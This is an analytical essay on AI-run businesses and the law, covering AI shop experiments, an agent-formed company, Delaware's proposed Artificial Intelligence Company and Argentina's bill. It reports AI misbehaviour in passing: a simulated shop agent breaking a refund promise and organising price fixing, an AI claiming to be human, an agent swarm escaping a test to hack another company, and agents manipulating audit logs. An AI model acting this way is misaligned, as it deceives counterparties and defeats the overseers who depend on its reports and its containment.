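This section covers these four kinds of firm because they survived in some form, so it is risky to conclude that accepting duties helped them survive. Suppose 80% of new kinds of firm offer to take on duties, and the offer doesn't affect their chances of survival. There would still be a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that four survivors picked at random had all made the offer. Finding duties in all four cases is therefore weak evidence that duties helped. The firms may also have survived first and received duties later, rather than accepting them as part of a bargain, since legislatures have little reason to write rules for a kind of firm that has already disappeared.

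Some failed firms did offer to pay. In 2001 Napster proposed to pay record companies and artists $1 billion over five years, and the record companies refused. Aereo lost in the Supreme Court in 2014, partly because it looked so much like a cable company. It then asked to pay the copyright fees that cable companies pay, but the Copyright Office would not treat it as a cable company. Neither firm could get permission from the people whose property it used.

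These two left good records because they were famous and went to court. A kind of firm that gave up after one letter from a regulator probably left no records that a researcher would find. England between 1844 and 1856 is a partial exception, because promoters had to register a company before they finished forming it, so historians can count the companies that were registered but never fully formed. Before 1844, a failed company may survive only as an advertisement in an old newspaper, and nobody can say how many of its promoters had been willing to let outsiders inspect their accounts.

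## AI-run firms and the rules that require a human

Courts and regulators could usually find a person to hold responsible for what Uber, Binance or a failed Victorian bank had done. By late 2026, AI systems were making most of the daily decisions in a few small businesses, but these businesses also had people who could be held responsible. Several legal rules more or less ensure that such businesses have someone in that position.

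### Shops with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that studies how AI systems behave when they work on their own, has done much of the testing. Its Vending-Bench, published in February 2025, simulates a vending-machine business. An AI model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices over months of simulated time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with cash and stock worth about $2,200 on average, while a person given the same task ended with about $840. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

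Later models did much better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a revised version that lasts a simulated year, though Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn around $63,000. The model had instructions to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and never sent it. When competing with other machines, it organized a price-fixing agreement, which would be illegal in a real market.

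Real customers were harder to handle than simulated ones. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom that year. The shop lost money. Claudius let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

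Anthropic then gave the project newer models and customer-management software, and opened machines in New York and London. Losing weeks became rare. The AI still made legal mistakes and remained easy to manipulate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Claudius was ready to lock in the price of a large onion purchase months ahead, until someone pointed out that a 1958 federal law bans onion futures. It also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

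In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an AI system called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm under an AI manager called Mona. According to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and when staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

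These tests show that AI systems can do much of a shop manager's job, though they make mistakes that a human manager would be unlikely to make. They are weaker evidence of whether such a shop could survive commercially. Anthropic's customers were largely its own employees, and the founders of Andon Labs said they wanted to understand how AI models behave (Leib, 2026, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*). An owner who is paying for research can accept losses that would close an ordinary shop.

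Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and gives Luna's title as owner, but American law does not let software own a business. Andon Labs says it formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, so an attendant could take a wage complaint to a company with human founders.

### Manfred's company

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of tasks without a person directing each step. On 1 May 2026, an agent called Manfred posted on X that it had a tax number, an insured bank account and a digital wallet. It also wrote, "I do not need permission to exist," according to Redwerk's *Responsibility Gap* (2026). Manfred's developer, Justice Conder, runs ClawBank, a project that helps agents set up companies and handle money.

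The crypto news site CoinDesk based its report on a statement by Conder, which *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) also quotes. Conder said that, to ClawBank's knowledge, no AI agent had formed its own corporation before. According to ClawBank, Manfred completed Form SS-4, the application for a federal tax number, on the Internal Revenue Service website and received the number within seconds. It then opened the bank account.

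A company is created when a state accepts its founding document, not when it gets a tax number. ClawBank's developer works in Ohio, and two agents it later used to sign a contract had companies there. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to sign the articles of a limited liability company, or LLC, and requires its agent for receiving legal papers to accept the appointment in writing. If Manfred's company is also in Ohio, a person or existing company should have signed its articles.

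The tax form raises the same problem. It requires a "responsible party", an individual with a taxpayer number who ultimately controls the company. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) observes that either ClawBank named Conder or another human, in which case Manfred does not officially control the company, or the form was inaccurate. ClawBank had not said publicly which it was.

The accounts also disagree about how much people were involved. BlockEden.xyz repeats the claim that no human signed the founding documents, but *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, a favourable article about ClawBank's agents, says a human was involved at "the original filing step". Most likely, a person was responsible for the application and software filled it in. That would still be an advance in automation, but accountants and formation agents have long filled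 in the same forms for clients' companies without becoming their owners.

ClawBank now sells company formation to other customers, with an agent in charge of the business from the first day. Redwerk lists S corporations among the choices. The government taxes an S corporation's profits as its shareholders' income, and the shareholders must be individuals or certain trusts, estates and charities. Software does not qualify, so a customer who picks an S corporation needs an owner that tax law already recognizes.

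### Where the law requires a person

Four rules cause most of the difficulty for an American company without humans:

| Occasion | What the rule demands | What it is mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a Delaware corporation | Every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being | Giving shareholders somebody who owes them duties and whom they can sue |
| Getting a federal tax number | The company must name an individual who controls it | Letting the tax authority find whoever is behind the company |
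| Opening a bank account | The bank must identify the main human owners and one person who manages the company | Making money laundering and sanctions evasion easier to trace |
| Appearing in court | A company must generally act through a licensed lawyer | Giving the court a competent representative whom it can discipline |

The director rule is easy to avoid because it applies to corporations, and an LLC need not have directors. Its members can run it themselves or appoint a manager, and Delaware allows that manager to be another company. Wyoming's original DAO law allowed management by algorithm. A corporation can also keep human directors who delegate nearly everything to software, although they may be liable for failing to supervise if they never check what it does.

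The Internal Revenue Service does not accept a nominee, someone who lends a name to the application but has little real authority over the company. Putting Conder's name on the form would therefore have been wrong if Manfred controlled its company. If Conder could switch Manfred off and take the money, he was probably the right person to name, but then the company was not run without humans.

Banks must identify any individual who owns at least 25% of a company, and also one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. If ten people own 10% each, the bank doesn't have to identify any of them as owners, but it must still identify a manager. ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) explains that investigators care because a human is responsible even when criminals use a shell company to hide money, and AI might change that.

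Firms that sell banking to AI agents still check a human's identity. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* says a human owner must supply a social security number, a photograph of a driving licence and a selfie, though an agent can handle the rest of the application. Meow describes this as a deliberate choice, not a technical limitation. Bank of Bots announced a loan that an AI agent applied for, signed and received on its own, but The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* adds that the agent's human operator had passed an identity check.

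The government has relaxed a related rule in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which would have made most small companies report their human owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. It did this to reduce paperwork, not to help AI. The change left banks to do more of the work of finding out who is behind a company.

A lawyer speaks for a client in court but is not liable for the client's debts. A company without humans could hire a lawyer if it had money and some way to give instructions. Without a lawyer, it would probably lose by default, as Ooki DAO did. Some small-claims courts let an employee appear for a company instead, but the employee is also human.

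One cooperative person could satisfy the first three rules without making any ordinary business decisions, provided that he or she kept real power over the company. The rules would therefore give the authorities someone to ask about the firm, but they wouldn't ensure that any person understood its decisions. A bank that has copied the owner's driving licence may not know why the software transferred $40,000, and the owner may not know either.

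### An LLC that nobody belongs to

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thought that a company could do without even this person. He set out the idea in a 2014 article about bitcoin and "independently wealthy software" and developed it in later work.

Suppose a programmer forms an LLC and becomes its only member. She signs an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, which requires the company to follow whatever instructions a particular trading program produces. She puts $50,000 into the company's account, then resigns as a member without appointing a replacement. The money stays in the account because it belongs to the company. If the company continues to exist, the agreement still requires it to follow the program, and no member is left to change the agreement.

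The program would act through the company without being a legal person itself. When it chose to buy something, the company would be the buyer and would own the goods. Bayern relied on the freedom that LLC statutes already give founders to write their own rules, so he did not need a legislature to grant AI any rights.

The obvious obstacle is that many statutes dissolve an LLC with no members. A model law that several states have adopted does this after 90 days without a member. Bayern replied that the model law lists the provisions an operating agreement cannot change, and this one is not on the list, so the programmer could override it in the agreement before she left. He also suggested using two LLCs, each the only member of the other, so that neither would be without a member.

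Delaware's statute is less helpful to him because it dissolves a memberless LLC unless a new member joins within 90 days or another period set in the agreement. A drafter might set the period at a thousand years, but a judge could easily decide that the legislature meant to give a dead owner's heirs time to take over, not to let a company continue without members.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, argued more broadly that courts would not honour Bayern's method even where a statute's wording seemed to allow it. Legislators wrote these laws for businesses with owners, he reasoned, and nothing suggests that they meant to let software acquire the powers of a legal person through a gap in the rules on dissolution.

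Courts do sometimes enforce company law to the letter, as the House of Lords did for Aron Salomon's boot company. But they would have to go further to accept Bayern's device. Salomon's company had the number of members that the statute required, and everyone knew which human being it served. Scherer's prediction seems more likely than not to be right, though no reported case appears to have tested a deliberately memberless LLC.

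The device would also run into trouble outside company law. A company must tell the Internal Revenue Service within 60 days if its responsible party changes, and after the programmer resigned, it would have no individual to name. A bank that noticed she had gone could freeze or close the account. Money in a crypto wallet that the program controlled might still be safe from both the IRS and the bank for some time. Delaware's proposal for an AI-managed company avoids the memberless problem by requiring one member, according to Fortune (2026).

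### States that deny AI personhood

Other states, by contrast, have been legislating against AI personhood. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Oklahoma House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

Tennessee's legislature passed its bill in April 2026, by 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) says the bill excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in late June, but a Tennessee bill becomes law without the governor's signature unless he vetoes it in time. Tennessee is therefore probably the fourth state with such a law.

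Supporters of laws denying AI personhood have mostly talked about AI companions and rights, not companies. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer and mentioned people who want to marry chatbots. The Regulatory Review's article criticizes the laws as premature because they settle the question permanently while research on AI is still under way.

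Laws that deny AI personhood may have little effect on AI-run firms. Under Idaho's statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood" in the state. But in an AI-run LLC, the company is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions, so Bayern's program would not need personhood any more than a company's accounting software does.

A company form designed for AI might be more open to legal challenge. The Idaho statute expressly protects corporations and other entities that the state recognized before July 2022, but it has no provision for forms that another state invents later. A lawyer could argue that a Delaware company under AI management is simply a company, and that Idaho should respect it under the internal affairs doctrine. An opponent could answer that Idaho would in effect be granting personhood to AI.

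Ohio's pending bill would affect AI-run firms more directly, because it would bar AI systems from acting as managers or owning property, in addition to denying them personhood. If it passed, ClawBank might have to give a human the manager's title or register its agents' companies elsewhere.

### Cars without drivers

Legislators have already removed some requirements for a human, most visibly in traffic law. In 2016 Michigan decided that an automated driving system, when engaged, counts as the driver in judging whether a car has obeyed traffic rules. In 2017 Texas treated such a system as licensed to drive but made the system's owner the legal operator for traffic offences, even if the owner was not in the car.

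Both states attached conditions. Texas required driverless cars to be insured, carry a recording device and be capable of obeying traffic law. In 2025, it added a requirement that commercial driverless vehicles have state authorization, which officials can suspend if the vehicles endanger the public. Michigan let manufacturers run driverless ride services, but made them accept liability for crashes where the driving system was at fault.

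To run driverless cars in California, a company needed a permit, $5 million of insurance or equivalent security, and a communication link between each car and a remote operator. In October 2023 the state suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit. The state could take Cruise's cars off the road without deciding whether software can be at fault.

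Smaller offences were harder to penalise. When police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send the company a notice of noncompliance instead.

These laws are only a limited precedent for AI-run firms. A driving licence mainly shows that the driver is competent, so a legislature can drop the requirement for a human once it believes that a machine drives well enough. But the rules on directors, tax numbers and bank accounts mainly identify somebody to hold responsible, which is still necessary however good the AI is. When California allowed cars without drivers, it could still deal with Waymo or General Motors, which have human directors. An AI-run company with no humans would have no such person to hold responsible.

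### Prescriptions without a doctor

The law normally requires a licensed professional to approve a prescription. In January 2026, Utah announced that a company called Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. The state allowed this through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited scheme that excuses selected firms from some rules.

The permission covered about 190 common medicines that a doctor had already prescribed. It excluded opioid painkillers, drugs for attention-deficit disorders and injections. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could handle that class by itself. Even then, the AI had to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

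Doctronic also had to report its results to the state, and it took out malpractice insurance that covered the AI's decisions. A patient harmed by a bad renewal could therefore claim against an insured company, and Utah could end the arrangement if the results were poor. The state accepted an AI's judgement on a narrow class of decisions, but its agreement was with a company that had human founders.

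## Bills for AI-run companies in Delaware and Argentina

Utah let an AI make one narrow kind of decision in its sandbox. Delaware has drafted a sandbox for whole companies, in which an AI agent would make nearly all the daily decisions. The 2 June draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new legal entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Argentina's government has already sent its congress a bill for companies that need no human shareholders.

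### One member and an AI manager

An AIC has one owner, the member, and one manager, which must be an AI agent. The agent runs the company's business and makes contracts on its behalf. If the company loses its agent, the member has to run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no agent for 30 days, so people can't use the form for a business they run themselves.

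An AIC must also dissolve if it has no member, and its operating agreement can't change that rule. The member does not have to be human, and during the trial it would have to be a Delaware entity, such as a corporation or an LLC, because the sandbox does not admit individuals as applicants. That entity must give a human representative's contact details to the AIC's registered agent, the firm that accepts legal papers for the AIC. Someone suing the AIC could therefore reach a human, though that person might know nothing about the decision in dispute.

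The member keeps the power to retrain the AI, read all the company's records, take out profits if enough capital remains, and close the business. Only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. However, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the main drafter, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits.

### What a court would presume

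Many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended. In a fraud case, for example, the buyer usually has to show that the seller knew a statement was false. When the seller is a company, courts look at what its directors and employees knew, but an AIC may have no directors or employees.

Under the draft, a court would presume that the AIC and its agent know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It would also presume that the agent intended its own acts and any consequences that a prudent person would have foreseen.

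Suppose an AIC sells a used printing press, and a repair report in the agent's files mentions a cracked frame. The buyer would not have to prove that the agent had looked at the report. The AIC could presumably try to rebut the presumption, but the draft does not explain how. A model trained on much of the internet can derive many facts that no human manager would know, so the rule may reach further than its drafters meant. In *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the law firm Fasken considers it uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice.

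They do not apply to the member. For example, a claimant who wants the member to pay for a wilful violation of law still has to show what the member itself knew or should have known.

The agent must document every action in a signed record, the AIC's activity log, and the member must do the same for its own actions. The member must keep the business records for at least two years after the trial and show them to the state on request. These records include all of the agent's inputs and outputs, but the agent does not have to record its reasons.

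### A claim larger than the company

An AIC's member does not owe the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. This protection does not apply if the member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. The member also remains responsible for its own conduct, so someone the AIC harmed might sue the member for designing or supervising the agent carelessly.

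In return, the member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The company's assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or near-cash assets, be able to pay its debts on time, have enough capital for its line of business, and be able to keep trading. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, so it is hard to judge how much protection creditors would have.

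If the AIC met this test when something went wrong, a claimant can't make the member pay merely by arguing that the company was the member's tool or agent. If the AIC failed the test, the claimant can make that argument but still has to prove it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the minimum is $250,000 and an AIC has $400,000 in cash and owes its suppliers $50,000. It passes the asset test because its cash exceeds $300,000, the sum of the minimum and its debt. The agent then supplies faulty software to a factory, which loses $2 million and wins a judgment for that sum. The AIC now owes $2.05 million but has only $400,000. If the member owes nothing more, the creditors get about 19.5 cents for each dollar they are owed.

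But another clause requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor may enforce this duty on the company's behalf. To pass the asset test again, the AIC would need more than $2.3 million, so the member would have to add more than $1.9 million. The factory would then get everything it is owed. The last column below shows what happens if the member must add capital but has only $100,000.

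| | Member owes nothing more | Member must add capital and can | Member must add capital but has only $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money available to creditors | $400,000 | over $2.3 million | $500,000 |
| Paid to the factory | about $390,000 | $2 million | about $488,000 |
| Factory's remaining loss | about $1.61 million | none | about $1.51 million |

It is unclear which result the drafters intended. The member's lawyer would point to the clause that frees the member from the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The member might also dissolve the AIC as soon as the claim arrived and argue that the duty to add capital had ended. The factory's lawyer would answer that creditors mainly need to enforce that duty when the company has run short of money. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, notes that Ann Lipton, who writes on business law, questions whether an AIC would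 protect its owners. The conflict between these clauses is one reason to share her doubt.

If the factory's lawyer is right, the shield gives a rich member little protection, so a large company would have a reason to set up a subsidiary with just enough capital to satisfy the state and make that subsidiary the member. Ordinary limited liability would then protect the parent. Critics have asked whether Delaware should require insurance or a guarantee from the parent company, according to Fasken, and the June draft requires neither.

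### Disclosure, exemptions and shutdown

An AIC's name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company", "A.I.C." or "AIC". During the trial, it could do business only with other entities, not with individual consumers. Before dealing with another entity, it would have to disclose who its member is, that the law limits the member's liability, that the state does not endorse the project, when the trial will end, and where to complain. Any entity that made a deal after getting these disclosures would have to take any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury.

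The factory in the example could have read the warning and asked for a guarantee. But like the word "Limited" in a Victorian company's name, the warning would not help a neighbour injured in a fire started by the faulty software.

An applicant could also ask to be exempt from Delaware statutes, regulations or licensing requirements that it lists in its application. Criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply, and the agency in charge of a rule could veto an exemption from it. Two members of the subcommittee behind the draft told Spotlight Delaware that they couldn't predict which rules applicants would want to avoid. Delaware can't waive federal law, so an AIC would still have to name an individual to get a tax number.

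A committee with ten voting members would decide which applicants to admit. The Secretary of State would chair it, and she and the governor would appoint six of the other members and could remove them at any time. The Secretary and those six could approve an applicant even if the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission all voted no. Applicants and opponents could not appeal the decision to a court.

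If the Secretary had reasonable grounds to believe that an AIC was breaking the law, going beyond its approved activity or harming residents, she could suspend its trial at once and order it dissolved. The member could appeal only to the committee. Before admission, the member would have had to swear that it could switch the agent off, and explain how it would fulfil or transfer the AIC's remaining contracts. Creditors, the Secretary and the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC, for example because it had too little capital.

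Each trial could last up to 24 months, but the sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, so a company admitted a year in would have at most 18 months. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

### Who wanted it

Delaware officials were considering the idea well before any company publicly asked for it. In 2025 the legislature passed a resolution telling the AI Commission to draft a law for a sandbox, and Delaware News, the state's official news service, promoted it as a way to attract AI companies. Government Technology reported that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an AI agent probably could not form an LLC under existing law because the process involved too many "human touches". She asked the commission whether the state should allow it.

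In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban suggested on X that a governor who wanted more revenue should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and stablecoins. "First to market makes a killing," he wrote, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's sandbox project. His reply shows that he was keen, but the project was already under way, so Cuban's post can't have started it.

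Zeberkiewicz works at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware law firm. The firm defended his role by pointing out that practising lawyers have always helped write the state's company law. They usually do so through a corporate law council. State representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee, explained that a separate body handled this draft because it was for a temporary trial.

The company most closely involved is Norm Ai, which builds legal rules into AI systems. Its founder and the Secretary of State presented the plan in Fortune in July. Their article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), announced that Norm Ai would lead a public-private partnership to develop the framework for participating companies. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* pointed out the conflict of interest,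 since one co-author would run the scheme and the other's firm was building it. Delaware paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The sum is small, but a firm that sells legal compliance for AI could gain much more if AICs became common.

The state has a larger financial interest. Taxes and fees from the more than two million companies registered in Delaware bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so 20,000 of them would raise $20 million, about 1% of what Delaware already collects from companies. A small trial would raise almost nothing, so the AIC would bring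 in significant money only if it became permanent. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move it into the state's ordinary law if the trial goes well.

### The case against the shield

Critics have concentrated on liability. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, described the AIC as "a solution in search of a problem" and worried it would let owners outsource liability. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia complained in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that Delaware had no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might cause. Andrew Baker of the University of California thought the state might be trying to give businesses legal certainty, but would most likely create an overly generous liability shield without properly justifying it.

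Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was "not trying to shield liability", only to define where it falls. But Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was a company's incentive to take part. He compared it to the protection any LLC gives its owners.

His comparison raises the question of why anybody would choose an AIC. An ordinary LLC already protects its owner, can hand most of its decisions to software, and has no minimum capital or duty to warn the businesses it deals with. An AIC offers possible exemptions from state rules and a clearer answer to claims that the AI was acting as the owner's agent. Companies that need those advantages might apply, but a company that mainly wants to take risks with little money could form an LLC instead. Delaware would then learn little from the trial about the companies most likely to cause trouble.

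The critics' other main argument is that penalties do not deter an AI manager. Fasken notes that human managers have consciences and fear losing their jobs or reputations, or going to prison. A fine on an AIC reduces the member's investment but does not frighten the AI manager. Supporters could answer that the member still has money at stake and chooses the AI. But Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, expects the limit on the member's liability to encourage riskier models.

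Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whatever Delaware decides, and that without a lawful home in the United States they will move offshore or onto anonymous networks. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, said that agents were already making transactions and that nobody was clearly accountable when something went wrong. This is a good reason to write rules for such businesses but a weaker reason to limit their owners' liability, because Delaware could require capital, records and disclosure without giving owners any new protection.

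In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Callahan responded to worries about such incidents by distinguishing a technical sandbox, which confines software, from a regulatory one. He compared them to a firewall and a fire code, and said nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. He is right that the two do different jobs, but Delaware's plan depends on the member being able to stop its agent, and those incidents were partly failures to control agents.

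### A letter from Congress

On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also feared that hidden interests might use the state's rules to shut out competitors. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, Comer asked for documents by 9 November, including officials' chats with AI systems, going back to January 2025.

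Meyer noted that Comer had written just before an election, and said the state would wait "till the political winds die down". Comer will presumably lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the House in January, but Congress could still threaten Delaware. Burns, who had his own doubts about the plan, warned that federal control of company law could destroy the state's registration business.

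At the end of October the draft had not reached Meyer or the legislature, because the full AI Commission still had questions about it. Legislators return in January 2027, and the bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members in each chamber because it creates a tax.

The proposal may also have changed since June. Griffith told Delaware Public Media that a lawyer would review each AIC's logs. Fasken says the AI would have to check each planned action against built-in limits. Neither requirement is in the June draft.

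### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's bill goes further on ownership, because it would allow a company with no human shareholders. By early July Milei's government had asked Congress to create this "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would run and which could sign contracts and hold assets. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) found that the bill still made a human answerable for the company's debts, although Milei had presented it as a company that could trade with no person in charge.

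Accounts conflict on whether the original text also required a human administrator. This matters because an administrator could stop a bad decision, while a guarantor might not learn of it until payment was due. In August there was a move to require responsible humans.

The Argentine plan is stricter about debts than Delaware's because it holds a person responsible even though owners are optional. Delaware's plan requires an owner but limits what that owner has to pay. If the responsible person's liability under the Argentine plan has no limit, the company in the earlier example, with $400,000 in cash and $2.05 million in debts, would leave that person owing $1.65 million.

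Few sensible people would accept that risk for a company whose decisions they could neither understand nor stop. The rule might therefore bring back human supervision without requiring it. Companies might also pay people with no assets to sign. Creditors could then collect nothing from the person who signed, so the rule would work only if officials also checked that the person could pay.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that company law could give AI systems the powers of a legal person, including the power to own property and lobby governments. A guarantor for the company's debts would not remove this danger.

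### The A-corp

The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI would run. They start from the problem of identifying which AI did something. Unlike a person, who has one body, software can copy itself, split into several agents or combine with others. An A-corp would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, so a claimant could sue it without first establishing which copy of a program had made the mistake.

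An AIC divides ownership and management in much the same way, and its registered name and single member would also help identify who is responsible. In either form, the money at risk ultimately belongs to humans. The threat of losing it gives the owners a reason to choose and supervise the AI carefully. Any effect on the AI itself would depend on the AI's goals.

### Legible to whom

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that giving an AI system a legal identity makes it "legible to law". They mean that a victim can sue and claim damages from a specific party, and that people can trace what the system did.

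They are largely right about the courts. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach argues that the law can't deal properly with AI agents unless it can identify who is responsible, trace causes, establish who had authority, and make sure there is money to pay. An AIC has a registered name, a human contact, a stated purpose, some cash and a log. The victim of an anonymous agent with a crypto wallet might have none of these to rely on.

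But a judge can decide a case against an AIC without understanding the AI, because the presumptions about knowledge and intent stand in for facts that may be impossible to establish. Suppose an AIC suddenly drops a small supplier, which then goes out of business. A court can identify the company and presume that the agent meant to end the contract, but the supplier still may not learn whether the agent was reacting to late deliveries, a misread invoice or a secret deal with a competitor. The AIC would be legible to the court but not human-legible, since outsiders could not understand why it acted.

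Ordinary companies can be opaque too, and courts often infer what their managers intended. But a lawyer can question a manager under oath and compare the answers with emails and what colleagues remember. An AI agent can also explain a decision, but its explanation may not match how it made the decision.

The logs might partly make up for this. A full record of an agent's inputs and outputs is more than most human managers leave, and an expert could rerun the agent with small changes to see which ones alter its decision. But the expert would need the same version of the AI, and the draft lets the member retrain the agent without requiring the member to keep old versions. The logs may also be unreliable, because the agent under investigation in an AIC would have written much of the evidence, and Fasken notes recent reports of agents manipulating audit logs.

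Most outsiders would not see the logs anyway. The draft keeps the records that companies give the state confidential, but lets officials share them with other regulators. The committee would have to publish a final report, but progress reports would be optional. A supplier could probably get relevant records by suing, but that is an expensive way to find out what happened.

Even the people who build and inspect these systems don't claim to understand them fully. Norm Ai executives concede in a background paper obtained by WHYY that agents' behaviour "may not be fully predictable" in every situation. Nat Purser, whose organization wants compulsory audits of advanced AI developers, says in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that understanding why models do what they do is getting harder. Delaware could make an AIC somewhat easier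 to understand by requiring the member to keep every version of the agent and publish an account of each serious failure. The June draft requires the member to report failures to the state, but not to the public.

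## Whether AI-run firms could change the rules themselves

People have done all the known campaigning for AI-run firms. In Delaware, the campaigners were state officials, a corporate lawyer and the founder of Norm Ai. An AI-run firm could in principle campaign for itself if its managing agent decided that a rule was costing money and tried to get it changed. There seems to be no such case on record. The closest is Manfred's claim that it needed no permission to exist, made while its developer was promoting a company-formation service.

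An agent could start lobbying to increase profit, without any political ambitions. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices in a simulated market because it was instructed to maximize its bank balance. A real agent with similar instructions might lobby against a licensing rule because complying with it costs money. Voters can usually find out who human campaigners are and what they want, but if an agent ran the campaign, even the firm's owner might not know about it.

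### Entry and growth

An AI-run firm could probably enter a legal gap more cheaply than Uber did. In the earlier calculation, a firm that spent $100 million needed a 20% chance of acceptance to break even. If software cut the cost to $10 million, a 2% chance would be enough.

The AI agent managing the firm also couldn't go to prison, which removes the threat that has made mobile-payment companies careful. Prosecutors could still charge an owner who told the agent to break the law. But if the agent acted on its own, and the owner neither ordered nor foresaw the offence, prosecutors would struggle to prove any crime that requires intent. Officials could still dissolve the company or freeze its bank account.

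A large customer base would give an AI-run firm less political support than it gave Uber. Software can serve extra customers at little cost, but customers like the service, and few of them care who manages the company. In the earlier model, users who each gained $50 a year had enough at stake to organize once there were 100,000 of them. Suppose a competitor with human managers sells the same service for $5 a year more. A ban on AI management would then cost each user $5 instead of $50, so it would take a million users to have as much at stake. A ban on Uber's private drivers was different because it also took away the cheap rides.

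Delaware's trial would also keep AI-run companies from dealing with consumers, so they would have no large group of voters to organize. Business customers might defend them, and a few large employers can influence a legislature, but those customers could also switch suppliers.

### Who would campaign

Airbnb's hosts campaigned for it, but a firm without drivers, hosts or staff has no such group. Its owners might be able to campaign instead, if the public sympathized with them. A retired teacher living on the profits of a small AI-run shop is the sort of person Airbnb's organizers looked for. A subsidiary of a large company would be a much less sympathetic owner.

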